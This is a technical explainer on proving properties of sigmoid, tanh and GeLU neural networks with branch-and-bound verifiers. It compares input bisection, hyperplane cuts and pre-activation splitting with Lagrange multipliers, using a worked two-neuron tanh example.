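# Input splitting versus pre-activation splitting for verifying sigmoid, tanh and GeLU networks

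## What is there to split when activations are smooth?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only selected inputs. The best-studied case is proving that an image classifier keeps the same label for a correctly classified picture when every pixel can change slightly. Engineers who use networks to control physical systems want similar guarantees, such as proof that a controller always moves a machine closer to rest.

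Both requirements can be written as proving that h(x) > 0 for all x in a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this template for many control problems. A box gives each input coordinate a lower and upper limit, and the input dimension d is the number of coordinates that may vary. The function h contains the network and the arithmetic that expresses the property. For the classifier, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines h as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so h is positive exactly when the label is correct.

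Finding the exact minimum of h over the box would show whether the property holds. That problem is NP-complete, as König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, and exact methods scale poorly beyond small networks. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the network may violate the property somewhere in the box or the bound may just be loose.

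The looseness comes from the activation function. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, called its pre-activation z, and then applies an activation function to z. The weighted sum is linear, and minimizing a linear function over a box is trivial, but the activation function is nonlinear. ReLU, the most common choice in the verification literature, is max(0, z), two straight pieces joined at 0. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(-z)) and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves, common in recurrent networks. GeLU is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip left of 0. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT, BERT and vision transformers among the models that use GeLU.

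### Linear bound propagation

The usual way to get a lower bound is to enclose each activation function between two straight lines and combine the lines algebraically. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) does this for activations of any shape with a method called CROWN, and DeepPoly is a closely related method. Suppose a verifier has proved that a neuron's pre-activation z lies in the interval [l, u] for every input in the box. A linear relaxation of the activation σ is then a pair of lines L and U with L(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ U(z) everywhere on [l, u].

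Here is one substitution step. Say the output is

h = 3σ(z₁) - 2σ(z₂) + 1.

To get something that is certainly no larger than h, replace σ(z₁) by its lower line, because its coefficient is positive, and σ(z₂) by its upper line, because its coefficient is negative:

h ≥ 3L₁(z₁) - 2U₂(z₂) + 1.

The right-hand side is linear in z₁ and z₂. Each of those is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so collecting terms gives a linear expression in those outputs, with new coefficients. We use the signs of these coefficients to choose which lines to substitute for the outputs, and repeat the process backwards until only the inputs remain. The result has the form h(x) ≥ a·x + c for all x in the box. We can minimize a·x + c without a search by setting each coordinate to its lower limit where its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit where the coefficient is negative.

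The lines depend on the pre-activation intervals, which the same procedure computes. It treats each neuron in an early layer as if it were the network's output, bounds it from below and above, and then moves on to the next layer. Because this repeats for every layer, Kern and colleagues say the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. According to Li and colleagues, a single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could already bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

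The bound loses precision only when a line replaces σ(z), because the passes through weighted sums and the final minimization over the box are exact. Each replacement loosens the bound by at most the absolute value of σ(z)'s coefficient times the relaxation gap, the vertical distance between L and U. The computed bound therefore falls short of the true minimum by at most the sum of these products over all neurons. A verifier can shrink that sum by choosing better lines for the same intervals or by narrowing the intervals, which is the purpose of splitting.

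### Branch and bound, and two things to cut

Branch and bound is a search that uses splitting. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too low to prove the property, it divides the problem into two subproblems that together cover the original and bounds each of them. It discards every subproblem with a positive bound and keeps dividing the rest. When none are left, the property holds for the original box. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2019) used this scheme as a common framework for verifiers of piecewise linear networks.

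According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN, a widely used verifier built on CROWN, first uses gradients to search for an input that violates the property, then does one round of bound propagation without splitting. It turns to branch and bound last, processing tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout without a verdict.

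*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of split. Input splitting cuts the range of one input coordinate, usually in half, and leaves the other coordinates' ranges unchanged. Pre-activation splitting leaves the input box alone and selects a neuron inside the network. The verifier chooses a split point p in the interval [l, u] of that neuron's pre-activation z and treats two cases, [l, p] and [p, u]. Each case adds a split constraint, z ≤ p or z ≥ p, to the limits on the inputs. Every input satisfies at least one of the two constraints, so proving the property in both cases proves it for the whole input box.

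An input split affects the neurons indirectly, by reducing how much their values can vary. A pre-activation split directly narrows one chosen neuron's interval, and the verifier can also use the constraint in other ways, discussed later.

### One cut settles a ReLU

For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line of the standard relaxation is u(z - l)/(u - l), which joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. On [-1, 1] with α = 0.5, the gap between the lines is 0.5 everywhere. Splitting at 0 removes the gap, because the ReLU equals 0 on [l, 0] and z on [0, u], so the upper and lower lines coincide on each half. The gap stays zero for the rest of the search, so splitting that neuron again cannot tighten its relaxation.

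*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio's paper on the verifier VeriNet, turns this into a guarantee. Splitting all N ReLU neurons in a network produces at most 2^N branches, and bound propagation is exact in each of them. Exploring that many branches is infeasible in the worst case, but the number is finite, and the search usually stops long before reaching it.

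No split brings the gap to zero for the smooth activations. The gap is zero on an interval only if the curve is a straight line there, which requires its second derivative to be zero throughout the interval. For sigmoid and tanh the second derivative is zero only at 0, and for GeLU only at plus and minus √2. The curve therefore still bends on every piece of positive width, however many pieces the interval is cut into. Accordingly, Henriksen and Lomuscio claim completeness only for ReLU networks. For sigmoid and tanh they prove soundness, which guarantees that a "safe" verdict is correct but not that the method will reach a verdict.

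The search can still succeed without exact bounds, because a proof only needs the accumulated error to drop below the margin, the distance between the true worst-case output and the value that would violate the property. A ReLU cut removes a neuron's error, whereas a cut through a smooth activation only reduces it, so it matters how much each cut reduces the error. The same neuron can also be worth cutting repeatedly, and 0 is no longer a special place to cut. Shi and colleagues built their framework, GenBaB, around the freedom to cut at other points.

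### Lines around sigmoid, tanh and GeLU

The linear bounds on a smooth activation are nearly always chords or tangents. A chord joins the two endpoints of the curve on [l, u], and a tangent touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there. If the function is concave on [l, u], the chord lies below it and every tangent lies above it. The reverse holds if the function is convex.

Sigmoid and tanh are convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right. If the pre-activation interval lies on one side of 0, the choice is therefore easy. If it straddles 0, a chord or a tangent may cross the curve and stop being a valid bound. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved which upper line encloses the least area with the curve, for any function of this S-shape:

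1. If the chord is a valid upper line, it is the best one. It is valid exactly when its slope is no greater than the slope of the curve at u.
2. If the chord fails, take the tangent at the midpoint (l + u)/2, provided that it is not below the curve at the left endpoint.
3. If that tangent fails as well, take the tangent that passes exactly through the left endpoint of the curve.

The midpoint in the second case has a simple explanation. The area under a straight line over an interval is the width times the line's height at the midpoint. An upper line has to be at least as high as the curve there, and the tangent at the midpoint is exactly that high. (The paper writes the touching point as (u² - l²)/(2(u - l)), which simplifies to the midpoint.)

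The touching point in the third case has no closed form. Henriksen and Lomuscio start at u and move left step by step, using a rule that makes every intermediate tangent a valid upper line, so the procedure can stop at any time without risking a wrong proof. Lower lines follow by symmetry.

For tanh on [-1, 1], the linear upper bound is the line through the curve's left endpoint that is tangent to the curve at about z = 0.458. Its slope is 0.816. The chord doesn't work because its slope is 0.762 and the curve's slope at 1 is only 0.420, so the curve lies above the chord just left of 1. The tangent at the midpoint 0, y = z, doesn't work either because its height at -1 is -1, below the curve's -0.762.

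Unlike sigmoid and tanh, GeLU has two inflection points. Its second derivative is φ(z)(2 - z²), where φ is the standard normal density, so the function is convex between -√2 and √2 and concave outside. An interval on one side of 0 contains at most one inflection point, and Shi and colleagues treat it much like an S-shaped curve. For an interval with 0 in its interior, they use the chord as the upper line and a tangent as the lower line. The point of tangency can lie anywhere between two limits, which come from the tangents through the left and right endpoints.

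The chord over an interval [l, u] containing zero stays above GeLU even when the interval reaches into the concave outer parts. GeLU is z·Φ(z), and Φ is increasing. For z between 0 and u, z·Φ(z) ≤ z·Φ(u), so the curve lies below the segment from the origin to the right endpoint. For z between l and 0, the same reasoning puts the curve below the segment from the left endpoint to the origin. The full chord passes above the origin, so it lies above both segments.

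Least area is a sensible criterion for one neuron but isn't necessarily the right one for the network, because the final bound depends on how the slopes of many lines add up and cancel. Kern and colleagues make this point and propose a method that covers all three activations. For any slope m, the method sets the offset of the upper line to the maximum of σ(z) - mz over the interval. This makes the line valid for every m, so gradient descent can adjust the slopes of all neurons together to raise the final bound. For sigmoid and tanh, the maximum is at an endpoint or at a point where the curve has slope m, and a formula gives those points. GeLU has no such formula, so the method bounds it once with a piecewise linear envelope and maximizes over that.

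With better lines, Kern and colleagues verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods. König and colleagues tuned the search for tangent points separately for each sigmoid or tanh problem and raised the lower bound by 25% on average. But once the slopes are the best possible for the given intervals, this method can tighten the bound further only by narrowing the intervals.

### How fast the gap shrinks

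Halving an interval reduces the standard error bounds for chord and tangent approximations by at least a factor of four. Let the interval [l, u] have width w, and let M be the largest absolute value of σ'' on it. At a point z in the interval, the curve differs from its chord by at most (M/2)(z - l)(u - z), which peaks at Mw²/8 at the midpoint. At distance t from the midpoint, the curve differs from its midpoint tangent by at most Mt²/2, which reaches Mw²/8 at the two ends.

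When the curvature has one sign on the whole interval, the relaxation consists of the chord and the midpoint tangent. The gap between these two lines varies linearly, so it is greatest at an endpoint. The chord meets the curve at both endpoints, so the gap there equals the tangent's error, which is at most Mw²/8.

If the curvature changes sign, either line may fail to stay on its own side of the curve. Shifting the chord up by Mw²/8 gives a valid upper line, and shifting it down by the same amount gives a valid lower line, with a gap of at most Mw²/4. The least-area lines have an average gap no larger than this. Since a nonnegative gap that varies linearly cannot exceed twice its average, their gap is never more than Mw²/2, again a multiple of w².

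The values of M over the whole real line are easy to work out:

| Activation | Largest absolute second derivative M | Where it occurs | Inflection points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.096 | z = ±1.32 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.770 | z = ±0.66 | 0 |
| GeLU | 0.798 | z = 0 | ±1.41 |

The sigmoid is tanh at half the height and twice the width, so its maximum second derivative is exactly one eighth of tanh's. On intervals of equal width, its ceiling is therefore also one eighth of tanh's. Sigmoid networks aren't necessarily easier to verify, though, since their weights may be larger and their pre-activation intervals wider.

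Halving a narrow interval quarters the gap. Compare that with an error proportional to w, where halving the interval would only halve it. The next table sets the ceiling from the law beside the largest gap that chord and tangent actually leave. (On the intervals with one sign of curvature, the tangent is the one at the midpoint. For GeLU on [-5, 5] it touches at 0, and on [0, 5] at 0.75.)

| Function and interval | Ceiling | Actual largest gap |
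|---|---|---|
| tanh on [0.5, 1] | 0.0241 | 0.0239 |
| tanh on [0.5, 0.75] | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| GeLU on [-1, 1] | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| GeLU on [0, 1] | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| tanh on [0, 10] | 9.6 | 1.00 |
| tanh on [0, 5] | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| GeLU on [-5, 5] | 19.9 | 2.50 |
| GeLU on [0, 5] | 5.0 | 0.17 |

The law is close to the truth in the first four rows, where halving the interval cuts the gap to about a quarter, but it is almost uninformative in the last four.

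Wide tanh intervals break the pattern because the function saturates. Its values all lie between -1 and 1, so two horizontal lines can bound it with a gap of 2, whatever w is. Halving [0, 10] mostly helps on the right half, where tanh is practically constant and the gap almost disappears. On the left half, the largest gap only falls from 1.00 to 0.92. The sigmoid behaves the same way, though its range is half as large.

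On wide intervals, GeLU resembles ReLU. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) proves that GeLU lies within φ(z) of 0 for negative z and within φ(z) of z for positive z. At a distance of 3 from the origin, φ is about 0.004, so GeLU nearly matches ReLU beyond that point. On [-5, 5] the gap is 2.50, the same as for a ReLU with the lower line z/2. A cut at 0 reduces it to 0.17, a factor of about 15, where the law suggests 4. Unlike with a ReLU, no single cut removes the gap completely.

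The third exception is narrow intervals near an inflection point, where the second derivative is close to zero. The gap there is already much smaller than the global M suggests, so splitting reduces it less. On [-0.5, 0.5] the least-area lines for tanh leave a gap of 0.0185, against a ceiling of 0.19. After a cut at 0, the gap on [0, 0.5] runs from 0.0099 at one end to 0.0178 at the other, which is smaller but nowhere near a quarter of the original. The factor of four is reliable where the curvature is roughly constant across the interval, as it is once the search has moved to small pieces away from the inflection point.

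### A running example

A network small enough to check by hand makes the comparison between the two kinds of split concrete. It has d inputs, each in [-1, 1]. Let s be their mean, so that s also ranges over [-1, 1]. There are two hidden tanh neurons, with pre-activations 2s and s, and the output is

h = tanh(2s) - 2 tanh(s).

The property to prove is h > -0.58. (Adding 0.58 to the output would bring it into the standard form h > 0.)

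The true minimum has a closed form. With t = tanh(s), the double-angle formula tanh(2s) = 2t/(1 + t²) reduces the output to -2t³/(1 + t²), which decreases as s grows. The minimum is therefore at s = 1, where all inputs equal 1. Its value is 0.9640 - 1.5232 = -0.5592, so the property holds with a margin of about 0.021.

Without splitting, the crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Since tanh(2s) is at least -0.964 and 2 tanh(s) is at most 1.523, h is at least -2.49. This method ignores that both neurons depend on the same s.

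Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence. The output coefficients are 1 and -2, so it needs a lower line for the neuron with interval [-2, 2] and an upper line for the one with interval [-1, 1]. The least-area choices are 0.5816z - 0.1991 and 0.8162z + 0.0546. Substituting 2s and s for z gives

h ≥ -0.3084 - 0.4693s,

and the minimum over s is -0.778. That is far better than -2.49 and still nowhere near enough.

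We can keep the lower line and replace the upper one with a shallower tangent, 0.5816z + 0.1991, which touches tanh at about z = 0.770. The two lines then enclose more area, but their slopes match, so the terms in s cancel and h ≥ -0.597 for every s. This looser relaxation of the neuron improves the network's bound by 0.18, which is the effect Kern and colleagues warn about.

No other pair of lines on these intervals does better. At s = 0.770, the first neuron's pre-activation is 1.540. Any valid lower line on [-2, 2] must lie on or below the curve at -0.770 and at 2, so at 1.540 it can be at most 0.6964, the height of the segment joining those two points of the curve. Any valid upper line for the second neuron must be at least tanh(0.770) = 0.6469 at s = 0.770. The linear bound there therefore cannot exceed 0.6964 - 2 × 0.6469 = -0.597.

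Even with the best choice of slopes, the bound without splitting misses the target of -0.58 by about 0.017, so the verifier has to split to prove the property by linear bound propagation.

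## How does bisecting the input tighten the bounds?

Suppose that the verifier bisects a coordinate x_j with range [l_j, u_j] and runs linear bound propagation again on each half of the box.

For the first layer, the effect is simple arithmetic. A neuron there computes z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, so its pre-activation interval has width

|w₁|(u₁ - l₁) + … + |w_d|(u_d - l_d).

Bisecting x_j narrows the pre-activation interval by |w_j|(u_j - l_j)/2 in both halves. For example, if z = 3x₁ - x₂ with both inputs in [-1, 1], the interval is [-4, 4], with width 8. Bisecting x₁ gives [-4, 1] in one half and [-1, 4] in the other, each with width 5. Bisecting x₂ gives two intervals of width 7. The two intervals overlap in either case because the other input still ranges over [-1, 1].

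No such formula exists for the later layers, so the verifier recomputes their intervals by propagation. These intervals shrink because the inputs vary less and because the narrower intervals in earlier layers allow tighter bounding lines there. Splitting x_j once can therefore tighten the relaxation of every neuron that depends on it, at any depth.

Recomputing all these intervals can easily become the bottleneck, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. To save time, a verifier may reuse some of the old intervals, which remain valid because the new box lies inside the old one. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that updating only some layers is sometimes enough.

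### One bisection removes 1/(2d) of an interval

Suppose all d inputs contribute equally to a first-layer interval of width w. Each contributes w/d, so bisecting one input narrows the interval by w/(2d). After bisecting m different inputs once each, the width is w(1 - m/(2d)). Halving the interval therefore takes d bisections, one for each input. Every contribution is then half its original size, so halving the interval again takes another d bisections.

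The upper bound on the relaxation gap is proportional to w², so one bisection multiplies it by (1 - 1/(2d))², a reduction of roughly 1/d. With ten inputs, a bisection narrows the interval by 5% and lowers the upper bound by just under 10%. With the 3,072 inputs of a 32-by-32-pixel color image, it narrows the interval by 0.016%.

These figures describe a single path through the search. Each cut also creates a second box, and the total can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes.

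The best cut narrows the interval least when the weights are equal. If one input accounts for 80% of the interval's width, bisecting that input reduces the width by 40%. But a cut that works well for one neuron may barely narrow the interval of another with different weights.

### The running example with ten inputs

In the running example, h = tanh(2s) - 2 tanh(s), let s be the mean of d = 10 inputs. We want to prove that h > -0.58, but the best lower bound without splitting is -0.597.

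Bisecting x₁ at 0 gives two halves. Where x₁ is negative, s is at most 0.9, and the best lines now give a bound of -0.510, so this half needs no further splitting. Where x₁ is positive, s ranges over [-0.9, 1], and the best bound is still -0.597.

The verifier has to continue with the positive half, so it bisects x₂ there, and the same thing happens. Any box in which some coordinate is confined to [-1, 0] has s ≤ 0.9, so its best bound is at least -0.510 and one propagation proves it. The all-positive box is the only one that needs more cuts:

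| Coordinates confined to [0, 1] | Range of s | Best bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [-1, 1] | -0.597 |
| 6 | [-0.4, 1] | -0.597 |
| 7 | [-0.3, 1] | -0.595 |
| 8 | [-0.2, 1] | -0.588 |
| 9 | [-0.1, 1] | -0.577 |

The ninth cut raises the bound above -0.58. The search ends with ten leaves, nine of which have a negative coordinate. By then the verifier has bounded 19 boxes, including the original.

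The first six cuts narrow the range of s by 30% without improving the bound, because the bound of -0.597 depends on the curves at only three values of s. The lower line for tanh(2s) meets its curve at s = 1 and touches it at s = -0.385. The upper line for tanh(s) touches its curve at s = 0.770, where the best bound is attained. As long as all three values stay in the range, no valid pair of lines can give a better bound.

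Confining a coordinate to [0, 1] moves only the left end of the range of s. After six cuts that end is at -0.4, and the range still contains all three points. The seventh cut moves it to -0.3, so the lower line no longer has to stay below the curve at -0.385. The line can then tilt up to the chord between the new endpoints, and the bound begins to rise. The bounds on the negative halves improve immediately because their ranges no longer include the point at s = 1.

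All these bounds assume the verifier finds the best slopes. With the least-area lines, the bound is -0.778 on the original box and slightly worse, -0.784, on the box with nine positive coordinates. On [-0.1, 1] the least-area upper line for tanh is the tangent at 0.45. It encloses less area on this interval than the line used before the split, but at s = 1, where this bound is lowest, its height is 0.874 instead of 0.871. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) also reports cases where tighter lines loosen the bound.

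A verifier can keep a child's bound from falling below its parent's by reusing the parent's lines whenever the new ones do worse. The parent's lines remain valid because the child's intervals lie within the parent's. Fully optimizing the slopes also ensures that the child's bound is never below the parent's.

### Choosing the coordinate

In alpha-beta-CROWN's branch and bound, as Li and colleagues describe it, the unproved boxes wait on a stack. The verifier takes a batch off the stack, bounds the boxes in parallel, bisects each box it could not prove, and puts both halves back. It also searches these boxes for counterexamples, which may be easier to find as the boxes get smaller. How much computation the whole search takes depends heavily on which coordinate the verifier bisects, and Li and colleagues give two common rules for choosing it.

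The simpler rule, which Li and colleagues call naive branching, cuts the longest edge, the coordinate with the largest u_i - l_i. It requires almost no computation. But *Closing the Loop* (2026) observes that the rule doesn't account for how the network depends on each input, so it may keep cutting a coordinate that barely affects the output. The choice of edge also depends on units, since expressing a length in millimeters instead of meters makes that edge a thousand times longer.

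The other rule, smart branching, weights each edge by its sensitivity. Propagation has already produced a bound h(x) ≥ a·x + c, and the verifier cuts the coordinate with the largest

|a_i|(u_i - l_i).

Suppose the verifier kept a and c fixed while bisecting coordinate i. The minimum of a·x + c lies at one end of that coordinate's range, so the half containing that end would keep the old bound, while the bound on the other half would rise by |a_i|(u_i - l_i)/2. The score is twice this increase. It does not include the gain from redrawing the lines, which is the only way to improve the bound on the half containing the minimum. This may help explain why Li and colleagues often prefer smart branching but warn that it does not always help.

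The running example shows how the score can fail. With the best slopes, the terms in s cancel, so every a_i is zero and all ten coordinates tie. The least-area lines give each coordinate a coefficient of -0.047, so an uncut coordinate scores 0.094 and a coordinate already cut once scores 0.047. The verifier therefore cuts an uncut coordinate next, as it would with the longest-edge rule.

Trial bounding measures the improvement more directly. In the version that *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes, the verifier tentatively bisects each coordinate in turn, estimates a lower bound for both halves, and keeps the cut whose worse half has the highest bound. (The paper calls this smart branching too, so the name refers to two different rules.) Each estimate takes about one backward pass, and choosing among d coordinates takes 2d estimates, which is 20 for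 the running example and 6,144 for the small color image.

Even trial bounding doesn't help choose any of the first six cuts in the running example, because the worse half has a bound of -0.597 whichever coordinate the verifier tries. The paper mentions ranking cuts by the better half, or by the product of the two bounds, as alternatives. Ranking by the better half would break the tie correctly, because cutting a coordinate that hasn't been cut yet gives -0.510 in that half, while cutting a coordinate from [0, 1] to [0, 0.5] gives only -0.554.

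Several other rules use gradients. ReluVal, a 2018 verifier for ReLU networks, multiplies the length of each edge of the box by an upper limit on the output's derivative with respect to that input. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, object that this limit may be very loose, and that even a tight limit may be reached only in a tiny part of the box. They estimate how moving each face of the box would change every neuron's interval, and choose the cut that brings the ReLUs closest to having a single phase. On ACAS Xu, a set of small ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance, this was faster on eight of ten properties. On one property, it reduced the number of search nodes from 464 to 164.

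That score relies on the two phases of a ReLU, so tanh or GeLU would need a different measure of looseness. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) use the gradient of the size of the set that encloses the network's possible outputs, a measure that does not depend on the activation. Like Rubies-Royo and colleagues, they want to rank cuts by their effect on the enclosure, because the network's gradient can be large where the relaxation is already tight.

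### Why boxes are convenient

Each half of a box is a box, so the verifier can reuse the same propagation code with two numbers changed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* lists this simplicity as a main advantage. Neither half can be empty, whereas restricting the range of a hidden neuron can create a subproblem that no input satisfies, and the verifier may spend time on it before detecting that it is infeasible. Splitting the input can also tighten the bounds at every layer, including layers before the neuron that a pre-activation split would target.

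The method does not depend on the type of nonlinearity either. Input splitting needs only a linear relaxation that tightens as its domain shrinks. Li and colleagues list tanh, sigmoid and GeLU among the operations that alpha-beta-CROWN supports, along with multiplication, division, trigonometric functions and softmax. For a product xy, one of the standard lower bounds is

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y.

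The error is (x - l_x)(y - l_y), which is at most the product of the two widths. Halving the range of either factor halves that maximum. The verifier does not need a special split point for multiplication, and it can treat a controller, a physical model and the property as one function h. This helps in control problems, where much of the nonlinearity may lie outside the network.

### Discarding the part that is already safe

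A bound that fails to prove the property on the whole box may still prove it on part of the box. If h(x) ≥ a·x + c, then h > 0 can be violated only where a·x + c ≤ 0, so the verifier can discard the rest of the box and compute new bounds on what remains.

In the running example, the least-area lines give h ≥ -0.3084 - 0.4693s, which is above -0.58 whenever s < 0.579. Any violation would therefore need s in [0.579, 1]. A second pass with the best lines on that range gives a lower bound of -0.559, the true minimum to three decimals, which proves the property without any split.

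The verifier cannot store the remaining region as a smaller box. If nine inputs equal 1, the tenth can still be -1, since the mean is 0.8. Each coordinate keeps its full range, so the verifier has to carry the slanted constraint s ≥ 0.579 into the next pass. The example is unusually favorable because both neurons depend on the same combination of inputs as the constraint.

Koller and colleagues apply this idea repeatedly within branch and bound. They represent the inputs and the possible outputs as linear images of the same hypercube, so they can translate a condition on the outputs into a constraint on the inputs. Discarding safe inputs reduced the average number of subproblems by 59.6% on ACAS Xu and by 65.3% on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Each iteration took longer, but the longest verification time fell by 53.5% and 37.7%, respectively. Their propagation method works with sigmoid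 and tanh as well as ReLU.

### Cutting along other hyperplanes

The running example needs nine bisections because each one cuts a single coordinate, while the neurons depend on the mean of all ten. A single cut along the hyperplane s = 0 would split the range of s in half. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) presents DCut, a verifier that makes such cuts for ReLU networks.

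DCut begins with ordinary propagation, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the inputs. It then picks a ReLU whose phase is undecided and divides the input region into up to three parts. The neuron is active where its linear lower bound is at least 0 and inactive where its linear upper bound is at most 0. Between these regions there may be a slab where the phase is still undecided. For a first-layer neuron the two linear bounds coincide, so two parts are enough.

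These parts are generally not boxes, but propagation requires a box. DCut therefore rotates the coordinate system so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, and adds the rotation to the network as an extra linear layer. It solves small linear programs to check whether each part contains any inputs and to find its limits along the new axes. These programs involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they do not grow with the number of hidden neurons. DCut also keeps the neuron bounds it has already proved, then repeats the propagation in the original coordinates to tighten them further.

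Hjort and Rezine illustrate the benefit with a network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y - x), for x and y in [0, 1]. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1, but the first propagation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Bisecting coordinates never completes the proof with this propagation method, because a box around the corner (1, 1) always contains points on both sides of the line y = x, so the ReLU stays undecided and the bound stays above 1. One cut along y = x completes the proof. The example is deliberately difficult because the output reaches 1, which leaves no margin for error in the bound.

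On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of instances. In one instance it verified 17,532 subproblems, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of instances, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the time it takes to solve the linear programs. ReluVal is an old baseline. Hjort and Rezine leave combining DCut with verifiers that optimize their relaxations, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, to future work.

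The experiments cover only ReLU networks. For tanh, sigmoid or GeLU, a similar cut would narrow the neuron's pre-activation interval without making the neuron linear, so each set of linear programs might tighten the bounds less. Such a cut can still be much better than a bisection. In the running example, cutting along s = 0 gives best bounds of -0.082 where the mean is negative and -0.565 where it is positive. Both are above -0.58, so this single cut proves the property with two leaves instead of ten.

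## How does splitting a pre-activation interval tighten the bounds?

After splitting a neuron's interval [l, u] at p, the verifier computes new linear bounds on the activation function over each shorter interval and repeats the backward pass with these bounds. Each subproblem also has its split constraint, z ≤ p or z ≥ p, which excludes inputs that belong to the other subproblem.

In the running example, h = tanh(2s) - 2 tanh(s), the pre-activation 2s has the interval [-2, 2]. The least-area lines for tanh on that interval are 0.5816z - 0.1991 and 0.5816z + 0.1991, which leave a constant gap of 0.398. Splitting at 0 gives the subinterval [0, 2], where tanh is concave, so the lower line becomes the chord 0.4820z and the upper line becomes the midpoint tangent 0.4200z + 0.3416. The gap now ranges from 0.342 at z = 0 to 0.218 at z = 2 and is about 30% smaller on average than before the split.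 By symmetry, the average reduction is the same on [-2, 0]. The improvement is well short of a factor of four because the original interval is wide and straddles the inflection point.

One split can tighten several relaxations if several operations use the same value. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the cell state enters both a tanh and a multiplication. Shi and colleagues therefore split the interval of the shared value, which updates the relaxations of both operations.

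### Why new lines are not enough

The new lines are valid only for inputs that satisfy the split constraint, but the last step of bound propagation minimizes a·x + c over the whole box. The minimum may well be at an input that violates the constraint.

This happens in the half of the running example where 2s ≤ 0. With least-area lines, tanh(2s) is at least 0.8400s - 0.3416 and 2 tanh(s) is at most 1.6324s + 0.1093, so

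h ≥ -0.451 - 0.792s.

Over the whole box, s can be as large as 1, and the bound is -1.243, much worse than the -0.778 that the least-area lines gave before the split. But this half contains only points with s ≤ 0. If the verifier minimizes over only those points, the bound is -0.451, which is above the target of -0.58 and proves the property on this half.

*Closing the Loop* points out that plain bound propagation cannot use a split constraint, so splitting a neuron may not tighten the bound directly. Verifiers can use the constraint in two ways.

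### The constraint in a linear program

VeriNet, the verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, passes the constraint to a linear programming solver. Propagation has already bounded the split neuron's pre-activation z by two linear functions of the inputs, z_l(x) ≤ z ≤ z_u(x). In the branch where z ≤ p, the lower bound implies z_l(x) ≤ p, so VeriNet adds that condition to the linear program. In the branch where z ≥ p, it adds z_u(x) ≥ p, which follows from the upper bound.

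The solver then looks for an input in the box that satisfies all the split constraints so far and at which the linear output bound still permits a violation. If there is none, the branch is safe. Otherwise VeriNet runs the input through the real network. If the violation is spurious, it starts a gradient search from that input for a genuine counterexample, and splits again if the search fails.

With the lines above, the output bound in the left half of the running example allows a violation only where -0.451 - 0.792s ≤ -0.58, which means s ≥ 0.163. The left half is constrained to s ≤ 0, so it contains no violations.

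The variables of this program are the network's inputs, so the solver does not have to represent the hidden neurons. This makes the constraint inexact for neurons beyond the first layer. Suppose a deeper neuron has the bounds s - 0.3 ≤ z ≤ s + 0.3, where s is a function of the input, and the verifier cuts z at 0. One branch then keeps every input with s ≤ 0.3 and the other keeps every input with s ≥ -0.3, so both include the inputs with -0.3 ≤ s ≤ 0.3. For a first-layer neuron, the bounds z_l and z_u are the same function, so the two branches overlap only on the cut.

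### The constraint as a multiplier

The other approach uses only bound propagation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced it for ReLU networks in *Beta-CROWN*, and Shi and colleagues adopted it for general activations in GenBaB.

Suppose the backward pass has reached the layer of the split neuron and the bound has the form

h ≥ Az + r,

where r collects the constant and the terms for the other neurons in that layer. In the branch with z ≤ p, the quantity z - p is never positive. Multiplying it by any number β ≥ 0 and adding the result to the right-hand side can only lower that side, so the bound remains valid:

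h ≥ Az + r + β(z - p) = (A + β)z + r - βp.

In the branch with z ≥ p, the verifier adds β(p - z) instead:

h ≥ (A - β)z + r + βp.

The split therefore changes one coefficient and one constant, and the rest of the backward pass is unchanged. β is a Lagrange multiplier, which moves a constraint into the function being minimized. For a ReLU the split point is 0, so the terms with βp are zero. The derivation does not depend on the shape of the activation function, so it also applies to tanh and GeLU.

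Lowering the right-hand side seems like an odd way to tighten a bound. It lowers that side only for inputs that satisfy the constraint, though, and raises it for those that do not. In the left half of the running example, the constraint is 2s ≤ 0 and the new bound is

h ≥ -0.451 + (2β - 0.792)s.

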